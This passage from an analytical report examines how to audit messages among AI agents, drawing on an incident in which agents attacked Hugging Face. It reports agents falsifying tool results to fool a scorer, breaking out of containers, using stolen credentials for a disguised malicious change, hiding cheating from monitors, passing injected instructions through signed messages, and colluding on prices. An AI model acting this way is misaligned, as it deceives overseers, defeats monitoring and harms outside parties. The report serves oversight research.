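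The two accounts may also differ on what counts as altering a log. If an agent makes a tool return a false result, a log can record that result accurately and still misrepresent what happened. In that case, OpenAI could fairly say that nobody had changed the log. The accounts agree about changes to older entries, since Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting earlier parts of its transcript. Or OpenAI may have been describing other attempts and had not counted these 96.

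So the statements can be reconciled only by assuming something that neither account establishes. OpenAI could settle this by comparing three records of each altered tool call in the 96 transcripts: the transcript, the log that a monitor would have received, and an independent record of what the machine ran. If the monitor's log matches the machine and the transcript doesn't, the two sets of logs are separate and OpenAI's statement holds. If the monitor's log contains the false result, the tampering reached the monitor, whatever "affected" means. The independent record must come from somewhere the agents couldn't reach, because some of them had broken out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine.

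### AI analysts and their mistakes

Capturing every message is of little use without a competent reader. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in API credits for running models over six days, or nearly $6 for each message or file and about $300 for each transcript. Most of this paid for agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the records and often directed sub-agents of their own. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three investigators could check in the time available.

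The AI analysts made several kinds of mistake. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts when there were none. An early search for deception did not find the altered tool records. A later search for tampering found them, but missed at least one case the investigators already knew about.

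The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as a harmless diagnostic. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

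This bias is more dangerous than a counting error because it is harder to catch. A recount can expose missing data, but if an analyst consistently excuses the agents, the whole report will be too charitable, and a second copy of the same model will probably agree with it. The model may also have had a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed.

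They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also say they could not have finished the investigation in the time available without AI help.

### Reading everything, sampling, summarising and tracing

People could in principle have read all 63,000 messages, which would take 1,050 hours at a minute each, or about half a working year. The transcripts were much longer, and many ran to several million tokens. Even if they had averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. People can therefore realistically read everything a small team of agents produces, but only models can do so for a group of this size.

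Random sampling takes little work and gives reliable estimates of proportions. A sample of 400 messages is enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share of traffic that concerns cheating. A sample also revealed how incomplete the first set of transcripts was. But sampling is nearly useless for finding a single important message. The post that gave other agents working Hugging Face credentials would have had a 1.6% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000.

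Investigators can find rare messages by having models summarise transcripts and then checking the results themselves. Wijk and colleagues ran 12 searches over all the transcripts, each for one type of behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages along with some random ones and wrote reports, and the investigators checked selected passages themselves. One search looked for agents that had considered warning people about the attack. It returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real, and none of those agents went on to warn anyone. A person can check ten cases quickly, but to find cases the model missed, someone also has to read a random sample of the passages it did not select.

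Tracing a message to the act it caused gives the strongest evidence of its effect, but requires the most complete records. One agent found that it could use a system that agents had broken into to email the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not send the email. A log of actions would not show the objection's effect, because the effect was that the agent did not send the email.

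Tracing can also show that a message had less influence than it seems. On July 9 an agent created a mailbox on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created one. Its reasoning shows that it thought of the idea itself because the board had become too crowded. Later another agent examined an existing mailbox and explicitly decided to copy it. Without the transcripts, both agents would seem to have copied the idea.

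To trace the effects of a message, an auditor needs to know the order of events, but OpenAI's transcripts gave no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. They could not go further and rerun the agents with a message removed, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use.

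For a large group, it makes sense to use sampling to measure what the records cover, have a model search for suspicious messages, and trace the few that matter most.

### Shorthand, concealment and messages made of numbers

Agents can write messages that are hard to understand without meaning to hide anything. The agents on the board wrote in shorthand because entries were short and their readers shared the context. For example, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen an answer that they thought would disqualify it. Auditors can learn such terms and get better at reading them with practice. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) repeat their warning that agents' messages may become unintelligible to people. The board only mildly supports this, since its messages were still recognisably English after five days.

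Agents could also hide meaning in ordinary-looking text. Obscure wording alone is poor evidence of concealment. Better evidence would be reasoning in which the sender says it wants to avoid detection, or wording that changes when the sender expects someone to read it. The investigators found in their searches that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but rarely about hiding from people.

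Some developers are working on groups of agents that exchange no text. A language model turns each token it processes into long lists of numbers and stores some of them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Normally the model then chooses a token to write, and another agent reads the resulting text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which an agent feeds its internal numbers back into itself as the next step of its reasoning, without turning them into words. It then passes its cache to the next agent, which continues from there. Only the last agent writes an answer.

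When agents exchange numbers instead of text, as in LatentMAS, an auditor would have no text of the intermediate steps to read. The operator could save the numbers, but nobody can read them as a message. The design is attractive because of its performance. LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than single models and groups that communicate in text, produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens, and ran about four times as fast.

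Agents can't easily start exchanging their models' internal states instead of text on their own, because ordinary tools don't give them access to those states. Developers therefore decide whether a group communicates this way, and an operator that needs to audit messages can choose a system that keeps them in text.

Stored numbers can influence an agent even in systems meant to use only text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test of seven families of open-weight models. After an agent abandoned a line of work, the software removed the text from its prompt, but the server kept the numbers it had cached for that text. In 25 of 63 cases, these numbers changed a decision that should have been protected from them. An auditor reading the prompt would have found nothing to explain the change. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

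### Does monitoring teach agents to hide?

If developers lower an agent's reward in training whenever a monitor finds a message about cheating, the agent can earn more reward either by giving up cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. When the monitor judges only the words, training rewards both equally. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, agents under strong pressure kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

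The Hugging Face attack gives some indirect support to the same concern. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, because they expected a scorer to check their tool calls. They did not expect it to read their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found no attempts to disguise it. The investigators suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' chains of thought. The agents, then, tried to falsify only the records they thought someone would check. This was not a controlled experiment, and other explanations are possible, such as what the agents had read about the benchmark.

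On the other hand, an operator who leaves messages unread to keep them honest gets no protection from them. The agents' openness on the board, for example, did not help Hugging Face.

The usual compromise is to read the messages but keep the results out of training. An alert can stop a run or start an investigation without changing the agent's reward. This reduces the pressure to hide misbehaviour but doesn't remove it. A developer that compares ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts may be choosing the one that hides misbehaviour best. OpenAI plans to use models to discourage misaligned behaviour during training, but its plan doesn't specify whether they will judge what agents write or only what they do, which is an important distinction for auditing messages.

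Operators can test whether agents are hiding cheating from a message monitor by giving them tasks on which the operators can detect cheating without reading any messages. Suppose agents cheat 100 times in such tests both before and after a round of training, and the monitor catches 90 cases before and 40 after. The agents cheat just as much, so the drop in alerts is a warning that their messages have become harder to monitor.

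### Messages with fixed fields

Messages are easier to audit when agents fill in a form instead of writing free text. In the bus team, the price worker wrote that a price was "confirmed", and the planner misunderstood. A form could make the worker choose between "listed in the catalogue" and "agreed by the manufacturer", and require a source and the name of whoever authorised the request. Software could then reject incomplete messages before another agent acted on them.

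Labels make a large collection of messages easier to sort, but someone still has to work out what the messages mean. The agents on the message board began many messages with labels such as "ASK" or "HOLD". Wijk and colleagues used simple text patterns to sort about 93% of all entries by type, although most of these were pieces of files. The patterns worked badly where the agents had no firm convention. For example, they picked out 351 messages as automatic reports about the scorer, but the investigators expect that most of these were false positives.

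Labels are also easy to fake if the sender fills them in. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment with a monitor that checked where content came from. A single planted line of text defeated a simple version of the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to the call that produced it solved the problem. The software that delivers a message should therefore fill in the sender, time and source, and leave only the content to the agent.

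A form with fixed fields can't express everything, and if it includes a comment box, agents can write anything there. They can also bypass the form if they find another channel.

### Recording what happens to a message after delivery

Suppose the planner tells the price worker not to contact the manufacturer, and the worker complies all morning. By the afternoon its working text has become too long, so software replaces the older part with a summary that leaves out the instruction. The worker then emails the manufacturer. The message log shows that the instruction arrived and the action log shows the email, but neither shows that the worker no longer had the instruction.

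Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, propose recording every such step, which they call a state transfer. A transfer occurs when an agent reads a file, saves or merges memories, or passes a task to another agent, and when software summarises the agent's earlier work. The harness, which is the software that runs between calls to the model, writes the record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

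Each record gives the time, the type of transfer, who acted and on whose authority. It also contains hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the content does. Labels show where the content came from and how far to trust it. Every record also includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone later alters or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match.

Losses during these transfers seem to be common. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set, but copying the constraints out separately beforehand preserved most of them. In another set they cite, software that merged memories kept claims but dropped the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when the system labelled each stored memory with its authority.

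Ordinary software can do many of the checks, such as confirming that a name or a file's hash is unchanged after a transfer. Checking whether a summary preserves the meaning of an instruction requires a model, and malicious text in the summary might mislead it. Shah and Kathrotia tested their system on 240 runs with planted faults. From the records, they could locate the causes and find violations that ordinary logs did not show, and the checks that needed no model took only microseconds. These results are promising, but they come from the system's own developers and cover only planted faults.

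The records also have to be nearly complete. In one study of shared memory, blocking the measured leaks required recording 75% to 90% of the content's sources. Current logs fall well short of what the proposal calls for. The existing records of agents' work that researchers replayed through a monitor rarely included approvals and never included times.

The proposal assumes that agents can't modify the harness or the store that holds the records, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that it doesn't cover unlogged channels. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through an unlogged channel, and some of them interfered with the system that carried out their tool calls. A hash chain would have preserved their false results just as it preserves true ones, so at least one record of what agents do has to come from a machine they can't control.

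## Oversight when agents belong to different organisations

A company that owns every agent in a group can record what they do on a machine they can't access, but it can't do this for another company's agents. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation can read only its own agents' transcripts and the messages that enter or leave the organisation, so it may not know which other agents its partners' agents have contacted.

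No organisation can map the whole communication graph from its own agents' records, and the share it can observe shrinks as more organisations take part. Suppose ten firms each run 20 agents in a shared marketplace. The 200 agents form 19,900 pairs, but each firm has an agent in only 3,790 of them, so even with perfect records it can observe at most 19% of the possible links. With three such firms, each could observe up to 56%.

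### Three logs of one delivery

Suppose the transport department orders replacement batteries for its electric buses. Its agent buys them from the manufacturer's agent, which books a lorry through a carrier's agent. The department wants to test the batteries on arrival, so its agent asks for them to be charged to 80%. The carrier accepts batteries charged to at most 30% because of the fire risk. The manufacturer's agent books the shipment under its usual description, "new batteries". New batteries normally leave this factory at 30%, so the carrier's agent accepts the booking.

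| Firm | What its log contains | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Transport department | The request for an 80% charge, the reason for it, and the manufacturer's acceptance | The booking and the carrier's limit |
| Manufacturer | The order for an 80% charge, the factory's charging record, and the booking | The reason for the request and the carrier's limit |
| Carrier | The booking for "new batteries" and a check against the 30% limit | The actual charge |

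Each log on its own shows an agent that did its job. Combining the carrier's log with either of the others shows that a lorry carried batteries at 80%. Working out how to prevent this requires all three logs, because only the department's log shows that it wanted the extra charge just for convenience. If the batteries arrive safely, nobody has a reason to check the logs, and the next shipment will go out the same way.

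Joining the logs is also difficult. Each firm files the delivery under its own reference number, and the carrier's agent may have passed the last part of the journey to a local haulier whose agent is unknown to the other two firms. A protocol such as Agent2Agent gives agents from different developers a common way to exchange messages, but it can't guarantee that they interpret those messages the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that even a structured field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to the two sides.

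Few firms yet have agents that interact with another organisation's agents. In consultations for their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. Software agents already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers and agree freight rates with carriers, but they still deal mostly with humans. However, a firm's agent can start dealing with another agent without the firm noticing, because a supplier or customer may start using one without telling the firm.

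### The framework written for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded that report, although, as Reid and colleagues state, it commits the government to nothing. Their 2025 guidance covered groups with a single owner. The new report sorts groups by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them.
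- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate themselves or which a marketplace sets. Each controls only its own agents.
- In open environments, agents meet strangers with no common authority. An organisation can restrict what its own agent does, and it can join voluntary standards, but it can't make others join.

Reid and colleagues use "distributed multi-agent state" for the risk that arises when the information needed to reconstruct an event is spread over many agents' contexts and no single record holds all of it. As a result, reviewers can fail to identify the cause, or can read every log and still be unable to work out what the group did ("oversight illegibility"). Both problems already occur inside a single company. When agents belong to different organisations, each firm's logs, identity systems and monitors cover only its own systems,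 which adds what the report calls "cross-organisational opacity".

Better records help only partly in finding the cause. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where records are missing from cases where the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. They also describe cases with no decisive step, because the harm came from many acts that were each reasonable. The battery shipment, like the bus report that left out the depot's building work, is close to this last kind, so searching for a decisive mistake would be misleading.

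For federated groups, the main controls are a shared identity system, a common log that no participant can alter unnoticed, and records that each firm signs for its own agents' actions. The report also suggests a common vocabulary, joint tests in a shared environment, compulsory incident reports, and monitoring across all the participants. A common vocabulary that required the charge to be included in every battery booking would have stopped the shipment, but incident reports would not have, because no incident occurred.

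Reid and colleagues recommend making agents' work easier to follow with a readable summary at each handover and a map of how information flows between agents. They also propose a test that any company could run now. Reviewers would use the records of finished jobs to reconstruct what happened, and the company would measure how often they are right and how many handovers they miss.

The three tiers and the named risk factors organise existing research and make it easier to see who can act, but nobody has tested whether firms that use them have fewer failures. There is more evidence for the underlying failures, although little of it involves agents from different companies dealing with one another. For example, Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which models leaked private information in about 40% of summaries of meetings with several participants, even when explicitly told to protect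 privacy. There is less evidence for the controls. The standard that Reid and colleagues cite for the common log deals with logs inside one organisation, and they argue that the idea would extend to several. They acknowledge that their discussion of environments that agents build and shape is mostly about what could happen.

### Identifiers, signatures and trace numbers

Before firms can combine their logs, they have to agree on which agent did what. Each identifier should point to one running agent, because a firm may run many copies of the same agent, and should lead to a person or organisation responsible for that agent. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes a design that does both. Each agent uses a digital signature to prove that its identifier belongs to it, and carries credentials, which are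 statements signed by a trusted issuer.

The transport department could, for instance, issue a credential that lets its agent spend up to 50,000 euros on batteries until Friday. The manufacturer's software would check the department's signature and whether the department had withdrawn the credential. The credential would reveal what the agent may do, but not its reasoning or target price.

The lookup is necessary because authority can change during a negotiation. Reid and colleagues describe an invented case in which a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while the agent is bargaining. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Withdrawing an agent's credentials can also take effect late. In the design that Budzyn and colleagues describe, a withdrawn agent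 can't renew its short-lived certificate, but it can use the certificate until it expires unless the other side checks a register at every connection.

An encrypted connection protects a message while it travels between two directly connected agents, so an eavesdropper can neither read it nor change it unnoticed. If both agents prove their identity, each also knows whom it is talking to, though on a typical web connection only the server does so. This protection ends when the message arrives. If the manufacturer's agent passes the department's instructions on to the carrier, the carrier can't tell from the connection whether the manufacturer changed them. But if the department signed them, the carrier can detect any change by checking the signature, however many agents have handled the instructions.

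A shared trace number links the records of one job. The department's software creates the number when it places the order, and every later message and log entry about that order, including the carrier's booking, repeats it. Investigators then don't need to match an order number, an invoice and a consignment note by hand. But an agent could omit the number or attach it to the wrong job, so the software that delivers the messages should add it, along with the sender and time.

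### An authentic message can still do harm

Even if the three firms had encrypted and signed everything, the description would still have left out the fact that mattered. Those measures would only have assured the carrier that the words "new batteries" came from the manufacturer's agent, that nobody had altered them and that no outsider had read them.

A message with a valid signature can still carry an attack. If somebody hides an instruction in a web page and the manufacturer's agent copies it into a message, the agent will sign that message with its genuine key. The carrier's software will verify the signature and deliver the instruction intact. Encryption can hide the attack from a monitor on the network between the firms, because the monitor can't read the message.

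Budzyn and colleagues point out that an attacker can take over an agent completely while the usual measures of a system's health stay normal. An agent may also behave well until a firm has approved it and misbehave after an update. Their design therefore also monitors messages, tool use and the programs running on the machine, and links these records so that an investigator can tell whether a suspicious action began with a user's request, a planted instruction or the model's own mistake.

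Such an attack is hard to recognise when the agents belong to different firms, because each firm may see only one odd action by one agent. Attempts are common where agents read one another's posts. Reid and colleagues cite a study that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Honest mistakes can also become more convincing once they enter a shared record. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A signature would have shown which agent made the file, and someone might then have asked that agent for its source, but the signature would not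 have shown that the list was imaginary.

### Should anyone see all the records?

A marketplace operator or a regulator could collect every firm's logs. It could then compare the batteries' charge with the carrier's limit before the lorry left, and trace a failure through all three firms without negotiating access to each record.

Central records would also help against harms that the firms profit from. Sellers' agents can learn to keep prices high by watching how competitors respond, without sending any message. No log would contain an agreement, and the sellers would have little reason to look for one. Reid and colleagues cite a study which found that after German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. That software did not use language models, but experimenters have since seen agents built on language models do something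 similar in simulations.

The main drawback is that the logs would expose secrets, including the department's highest acceptable price, the manufacturer's costs, the carrier's other customers, and personal data such as drivers' names. Removing the obvious secrets would not be enough. Reid and colleagues note that agents reveal private matters while being helpful, for instance by explaining why they can't accept an offer, and that a pattern of refusals and concessions reveals more. Anyone who could read every negotiation could work out most firms' positions.

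With central collection, an operator that sees everything and can suspend any agent could favour its own products or preferred customers. A single break-in could also expose every organisation's data. Letting competitors read the log might make collusion easier, because each seller could check that the others had kept their prices up.

How much an overseer needs to see depends on the harm. An overseer looking for matched price rises needs prices but not transcripts, while one worried about overcharged batteries needs one extra field on a booking form. Full central visibility is most justified when nobody can predict which facts will be dangerous in combination, but in those cases the overseer also won't know what to look for.

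### Arrangements between full secrecy and full disclosure

Firms can share less than everything in several ways:

| Arrangement | Would it catch the battery shipment? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its own log and releases it after an incident | Only if something goes wrong | Nothing until the release |
| Firms share who wrote to whom, when, and about which order | No, unless the charge is one of the shared fields | Each firm's partners and level of activity |
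| A trusted auditor reads all the logs | Yes, if it compares charges with limits before dispatch | All the contents, but only to the auditor |

Keeping logs local protects secrets best, but it gives a firm the chance to rewrite its log before releasing it. Each firm can send the others a hash of its log every hour, which exposes later changes without revealing the contents. But a hash can't show whether an entry was false when the firm made it, or whether the firm left an entry out. Signed records have the same limit. Reid and colleagues write that a signature commits a firm to the record's accuracy without proving that the action took place. The firms also need to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, how long to keep the logs and who may demand them. Firms should arrange at least this much, since otherwise an investigator may find no logs to combine.

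Shared metadata would reveal the unknown haulier and let someone draw the communication graph. It can still give away secrets, such as the department having started talks with a rival manufacturer. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data, which suggests that competitors will accept a limited exchange. But fraud harms every bank. Sellers whose agents have settled on high prices would be much less willing to share the evidence.

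An auditor has the best chance of noticing a combination that nobody foresaw, and it can alert the firms without showing them one another's logs. It must be independent of all of them, and its work at each firm depends on the same six conditions as any audit of messages, from complete capture to timely reading. It also becomes a smaller version of the central operator, although the firms can choose an auditor that doesn't trade in their market and give it only the logs for particular orders.

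Budzyn and colleagues propose doing some checks with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The manufacturer could prove that the recorded charge was below the carrier's limit and keep its other test results private. The proof would apply only to the recorded number, which might be wrong, and someone would first have to think to ask for the proof.

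### Can responsibility always be divided?

Complete records still leave open who should answer for a harm to which several firms contributed. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that some groups of people and AI agents allow no acceptable division of responsibility. They set four requirements:

- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
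- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew when they acted.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is above a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 100%.

The result concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. For example, a purchasing manager instructs the department's agent, which writes to the manufacturer's agent, which reports back to the manager. Tibebu and Shemtaga score an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop. They argue that there are outcomes which only the loop's members can affect and which no member can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of n members then add up to at most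 n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/n.

In the loop of three, the threshold is 2/3. If both agents score 0.9 for acting outside approval and 0.8 for independent beliefs, Λ is 0.72, which is above the threshold. Each member can then bear at most 28% of the responsibility, so the three together can bear at most 84%, and at least 16% falls to nobody.

The sum is correct, but the foreseeability requirement is hard to accept, because it causes the same problem without any AI. Suppose a driver alone on a road knowingly takes a 1% risk of hitting a wall, and hits it. The requirement limits the driver's share of responsibility to 1%, but under completeness somebody must bear the other 99%. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible, since the danger was obvious even though a crash was unlikely. Tibebu and Shemtaga base the requirement partly on the legal idea that liability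 should match the probability that the defendant's act caused the harm. That probability is close to 100% for this driver, and it is different from the probability, before the crash, that one would happen.

The limit on foresight is doubtful too. In the main text's sketch of the proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that each member's knowledge carries little information about the outcome, and conclude that no member can give the outcome a high probability. This doesn't follow, because anyone can give a high probability to an outcome that happens 99% of the time, even if they know nothing about the particular case.

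Completeness excludes an arrangement that courts already use, in which each of several defendants is liable for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for sharing accountability above their threshold, so their claim is only about splitting responsibility into separate shares. They also say that more oversight can't remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. But oversight can lower autonomy, and because Λ is the lowest score in the loop, making one agent seek approval for every action would bring the group below the threshold. Their tests used 3,000 artificial groups built from the same model, so the results can confirm the formulas but not that real groups resemble the model.

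The paper shows that if firms divide blame according to what each could predict, some of it may be assigned to no one. It doesn't establish that accountability across organisations is impossible. Firms can address this gap beforehand by contract. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles or owners in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. For example, the three firms could agree that whoever describes a shipment is accountable for the description.

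### Research that funders want

Most of the detectors that researchers have built work from the records of a whole group, which no firm has once several organisations are involved. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists work that this research funder would like to support, and asks for methods that still work when the agents have different principals and an overseer sees only part of what they do. It names four areas:

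- Detecting collusion and new forms of communication between agents from partial records, preferably with tools that protect privacy.
- Tracing failures to particular agents, interactions or chains of delegation, and building displays that let people explore a population of agents while it is running.
- Extending methods for controlling a single untrusted AI system to groups that cross organisational boundaries, and testing them against agents that try to defeat the controls together.
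- Designing incentives and deciding what to reveal to which agents, along with automatic halts and limits on how fast agents may act.

The list is one funder's unranked view of what is missing. The first item would probably help most with the problems in this section, because a method that needed only partial records would reduce the pressure to collect everything centrally.

Reid and colleagues identify gaps that research alone can't fill. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents, so an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. On Moltbook, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Nobody has the authority to halt a failure that is spreading across several companies' platforms. Data on real failures is scarce, partly because companies fear for their reputations. Public databases mostly contain incidents that the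 news had already covered.
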